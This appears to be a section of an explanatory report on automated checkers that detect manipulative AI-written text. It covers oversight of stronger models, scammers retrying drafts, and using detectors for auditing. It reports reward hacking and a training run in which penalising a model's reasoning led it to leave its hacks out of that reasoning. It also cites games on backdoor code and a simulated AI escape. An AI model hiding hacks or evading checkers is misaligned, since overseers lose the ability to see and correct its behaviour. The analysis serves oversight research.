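Checkers can also miss the same manipulation because of the text rather than the models. If a phishing email is identical to a real payroll notice, every checker that sees only the text will treat the two alike. Hossain and colleagues tried to account for question difficulty and found the frontier models' errors about as correlated as before. But they estimated difficulty from the small open models' answers, so they may have missed whatever makes a question hard for frontier models. When the text lacks the necessary evidence, a checker with different information, such as the sender's records, helps more than another that sees only the text.

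### When the writer is stronger than the checker

A small, cheap checker may have to judge the work of a much more capable writer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how this difference in ability affects oversight in four games. They measured general ability by Elo ratings, on which a 400-point difference means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

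| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success when overseeing a model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The overseer's higher success rate in Debate is little better than chance, because choosing a side at random would succeed half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The estimates come from curves fitted to the game results. They also assume that the overseer may work in steps that must all succeed, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

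These percentages depend heavily on the rules and don't measure the chance of catching a manipulative email. How each side improves with general ability may carry over better to real manipulation. In Mafia, more capable models were better at both deceiving and detecting, but detection improved faster. Stronger judges also did better in most of the debate tests, while stronger debaters won no more often. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than overseers did, because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

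The Mafia result seems to contradict the Among Us experiments by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, in which more capable models were better at deceiving but not at detecting deception. The makeup of the teams may explain part of the difference. Engels and colleagues had each model play all the villagers against each model as the killer, so a better villager model improved the whole team. In the Among Us games, a good detective usually had weaker teammates. Neither result shows that deception or detection will always stay ahead.

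An outdated checker is a more immediate problem. GPT-4o missed most of the fake articles in the collection by Wang, Koneru and colleagues, while GPT-5.1 caught far more. The articles came mainly from GPT-5 mini, which is newer than GPT-4o. A company that upgrades its writing model but keeps its old checker could therefore lose much of its protection, and it would have to retest the checker on the new model's writing to find out.

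### Writers that adapt to the checker

A checker's test score also overstates its protection if the writer can try again after a rejection. Suppose that a checker catches 80% of manipulative drafts, and that a scammer has a model write up to ten and sends the first one that passes. If the checker's verdicts on the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

If a scammer tries ten drafts, a checker that catches 99% of drafts would still let at least one through about 10% of the time, assuming the drafts' chances of being caught are independent. The real chance is probably lower because drafts of the same message tend to resemble one another. But a scammer who learns why each draft failed could improve the odds.

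A company can also use rejected drafts as evidence. If it only blocks them, the scammer can keep practicing without consequence. Counting each user's rejections may let the company notice a scammer after a few attempts, but it needs to allow some rejections because the checker will also reject honest users' messages by mistake.

Training a model against a checker automates this kind of practice. Each time the checker penalizes an answer, training makes similar answers less likely. The model may learn to stop manipulating or to manipulate in ways the checker misses, and either one lowers the number of flags.

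Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

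Those figures allow a rough calculation of what someone who read only the reasoning would have seen, assuming that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The reader would have seen hacking fall by about 10% while it rose by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

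This was one small run, and it was about shortcuts rather than manipulation. Training can also work as intended. When Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to prefer ordinary articles to propaganda, human readers confirmed that it had largely stopped writing propaganda. But that model learned from pairs of articles, not from a detector's verdicts. A developer who uses a detector as the reward needs human readers, or a second detector kept out of training, to tell whether the manipulation is gone or only harder to see.

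### What imperfect checkers are good for

Checkers with these weaknesses can't guarantee that a particular message is safe. They can still be useful for auditing, where the question is how often an assistant manipulates people. Suppose that a detector catches only 60% of exploitative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. An assistant that never exploits anyone would get flags on 5% of its replies. One that exploits customers in a fifth of its replies would get flags on

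0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

In a sample of 500 replies from each assistant, the detector would flag about 80 from one and 25 from the other, a difference far too large to be chance. An auditor could tell the two assistants apart even though a quarter of the 80 flags would be false alarms. A person would need days to read 1,000 conversations carefully, while a small detector could read them in minutes, and again after every update.

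The comparison works only if the detector has the same false-positive rate for both assistants. If one of them simply expresses more sympathy, the detector may flag it more often by mistake. Auditors would need people to check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each assistant. That is much less work than reading every reply, and the corrected labels could help improve the detector.

Screening individual messages is harder, because every mistake harms someone. A false alarm could make a customer miss a real deadline, and an undetected scam could cost someone their savings. One option is to have a sensitive checker flag messages for a slower check that uses other evidence. For the payroll email, the slower check might involve looking up the address of the company's real login page or phoning the payroll office.

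### What each kind of gap calls for

The right design for a checker depends on why it misses manipulation. If the text leaves out the relevant facts, a more capable checker won't help much, and the checker needs the sender's records or the assistant's instructions. A company that hosts other companies' assistants may already have those instructions. It could compare an assistant's advice with what the same model recommends without a sales goal, much as Jiang and colleagues did to set up their experiments.

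If a model writes manipulation well but overlooks tactics that are visible in the text, the remedy is a more specific question, labeled examples or a trained detector. Switching to another general model may help less, since general models seem to overlook some of the same tactics. Testing two checkers on a sample of labeled texts would show which tactics both miss, which is a better guide to their value as a pair than their separate accuracies.

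If models were worse at judging their own text than other models' text, that would be a reason to use a different model as the checker. So far there is little evidence of this for persuasive text, so a company shouldn't accept a much weaker checker just to avoid using a copy of the model that wrote the text. Where copies do share the writing model's mistakes, the checker should be a model that learned to judge in a different way, which may not be true of another company's model.

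With an enforcement gap, the system has to act on the label the model already gives. For example, the model could classify each request before answering, and the system could hold back any it flags. This could stop many openly harmful requests with little extra work, but it would not stop requests that hide their purpose.

People should also be able to correct the checker. They can verify a warning that gives a reason, such as "this page does not belong to your employer". If the warning is only the word "suspicious", they have to trust it blindly, and scammers rely on the same blind trust.
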